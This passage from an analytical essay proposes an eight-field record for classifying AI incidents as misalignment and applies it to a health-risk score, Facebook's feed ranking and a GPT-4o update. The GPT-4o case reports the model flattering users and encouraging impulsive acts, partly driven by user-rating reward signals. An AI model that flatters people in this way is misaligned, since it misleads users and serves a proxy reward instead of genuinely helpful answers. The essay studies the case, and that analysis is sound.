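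### A record with eight fields

A coder can avoid staking everything on one word by writing down the facts on which it depends. The record below is an original construction, not an existing standard, and nobody has tested how consistently people would fill it in. It has eight fields:

1. **Harm:** what happened, and to whom.
2. **Objective:** what engineers trained or set the system to maximize or predict.
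3. **Intended aim:** what the system was supposed to achieve.
4. **Whose aim:** the owner's, the users' or the public's.
5. **Evidence for a gap:** what shows that the objective and the aim came apart.
6. **Evidence of cause:** what shows that the gap produced the harm, ideally a test with a different objective.
7. **What the owner knew:** when people with authority learned of the harm and of a possible fix.
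8. **Rival explanations:** what else could account for the harm or the apparent gap.

The coder uses fields 2 to 5 to decide whether the system was misaligned and with whom, field 6 to decide whether that misalignment explains the harm, and field 7 to decide whether the owner made a mistake or a choice. Field 8 affects how confident the coder should be. The coder can enter "unknown" in any field, and GMF's labels "known" and "potential" would work well for the evidence.

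Facebook's ranking needs two records because its managers' knowledge changed. The table covers the later period, when they kept a boost for posts likely to be reshared widely.

| Field | Health-risk score | Facebook's ranking from April 2020 | GPT-4o update of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Sick Black patients missed extra care | False content spread further | Flattery and encouragement of impulsive acts |
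| Objective | Predicted medical costs | Predicted interactions, with extra weight for reshares | Several reward signals, including users' ratings |
| Intended aim | Find patients with complex needs | Worthwhile exchanges and reliable information | Helpful answers |
| Whose aim | The maker's and the patients' | The users' and the public's | OpenAI's and the users' |
| Evidence for a gap | Black patients were sicker at the same score | An internal memo on toxic and false reshares | Users' examples, and OpenAI's own account |
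| Evidence of cause | Strong: a new label reduced the disparity | Moderate: removing the boost helped on some topics | Moderate: OpenAI's early assessment |
| What the owner knew | No sign that the maker knew before the study | The harm and a partial fix | Some testers' vague unease |
| Rival explanations | Hospitals also wanted savings | People also share false posts without a boost | Other changes in the same update |
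| **Verdict** | Misaligned with the maker's aim, by mistake | Misaligned with the public's aim, by choice | Misaligned with OpenAI's aim, by mistake |
| **Reason** | It missed people it was meant to find | Managers kept the boost on other topics after hearing of a fix | OpenAI withdrew behavior it hadn't wanted |
| **Field that would reverse it** | Intended aim | Whose aim | Intended aim |

Suppose someone found a contract in which the maker sold the health score only as a forecast of spending. The maker's aim would then be to predict costs, which the score did fairly well. The score would no longer be misaligned with that aim, though it would still be misaligned with what the patients needed from it.

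The verdict on Facebook depends on the fourth field, which records whose wishes count. If only the company's aim counts, and by 2020 the company wanted interactions for their own sake, the ranking was aligned. The rest of the column can stay the same, including the harm and what the managers knew. Two coders who reach different verdicts can see that they disagree about whose wishes count, and they needn't argue over the documents.

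For GPT-4o, the verdict would reverse if internal messages showed that OpenAI had wanted a flattering model because flattery brings users back. Messages showing only that managers had expected the flattery and released the update anyway would not reverse it. The release would then be a choice rather than a mistake, but the model would still have departed from the aim of giving helpful answers.

The sixth field can change without reversing any of these verdicts. If OpenAI retrained the model without users' ratings and it flattered people just as much, the model would still be misaligned, but the ratings would no longer explain why. If the new label had left the health score's racial disparity as large as before, cost would still be a poor measure of need. The coder would have to look elsewhere for the cause, perhaps in missing data or in how doctors used the score.

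Filling in eight fields takes much longer than choosing a code, and for most incidents in the news several fields would be "unknown". Coders could reserve the full record for cases with an audit, an experiment or internal documents. If a database allows only one code, it makes sense to enter the harm, which is usually the best-documented field, and put the rest in the comments. The health score would then stay under "Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation", where someone looking for discrimination would expect it, and someone looking for cases of a wrong objective could still find it by searching the comments for "predicted costs".
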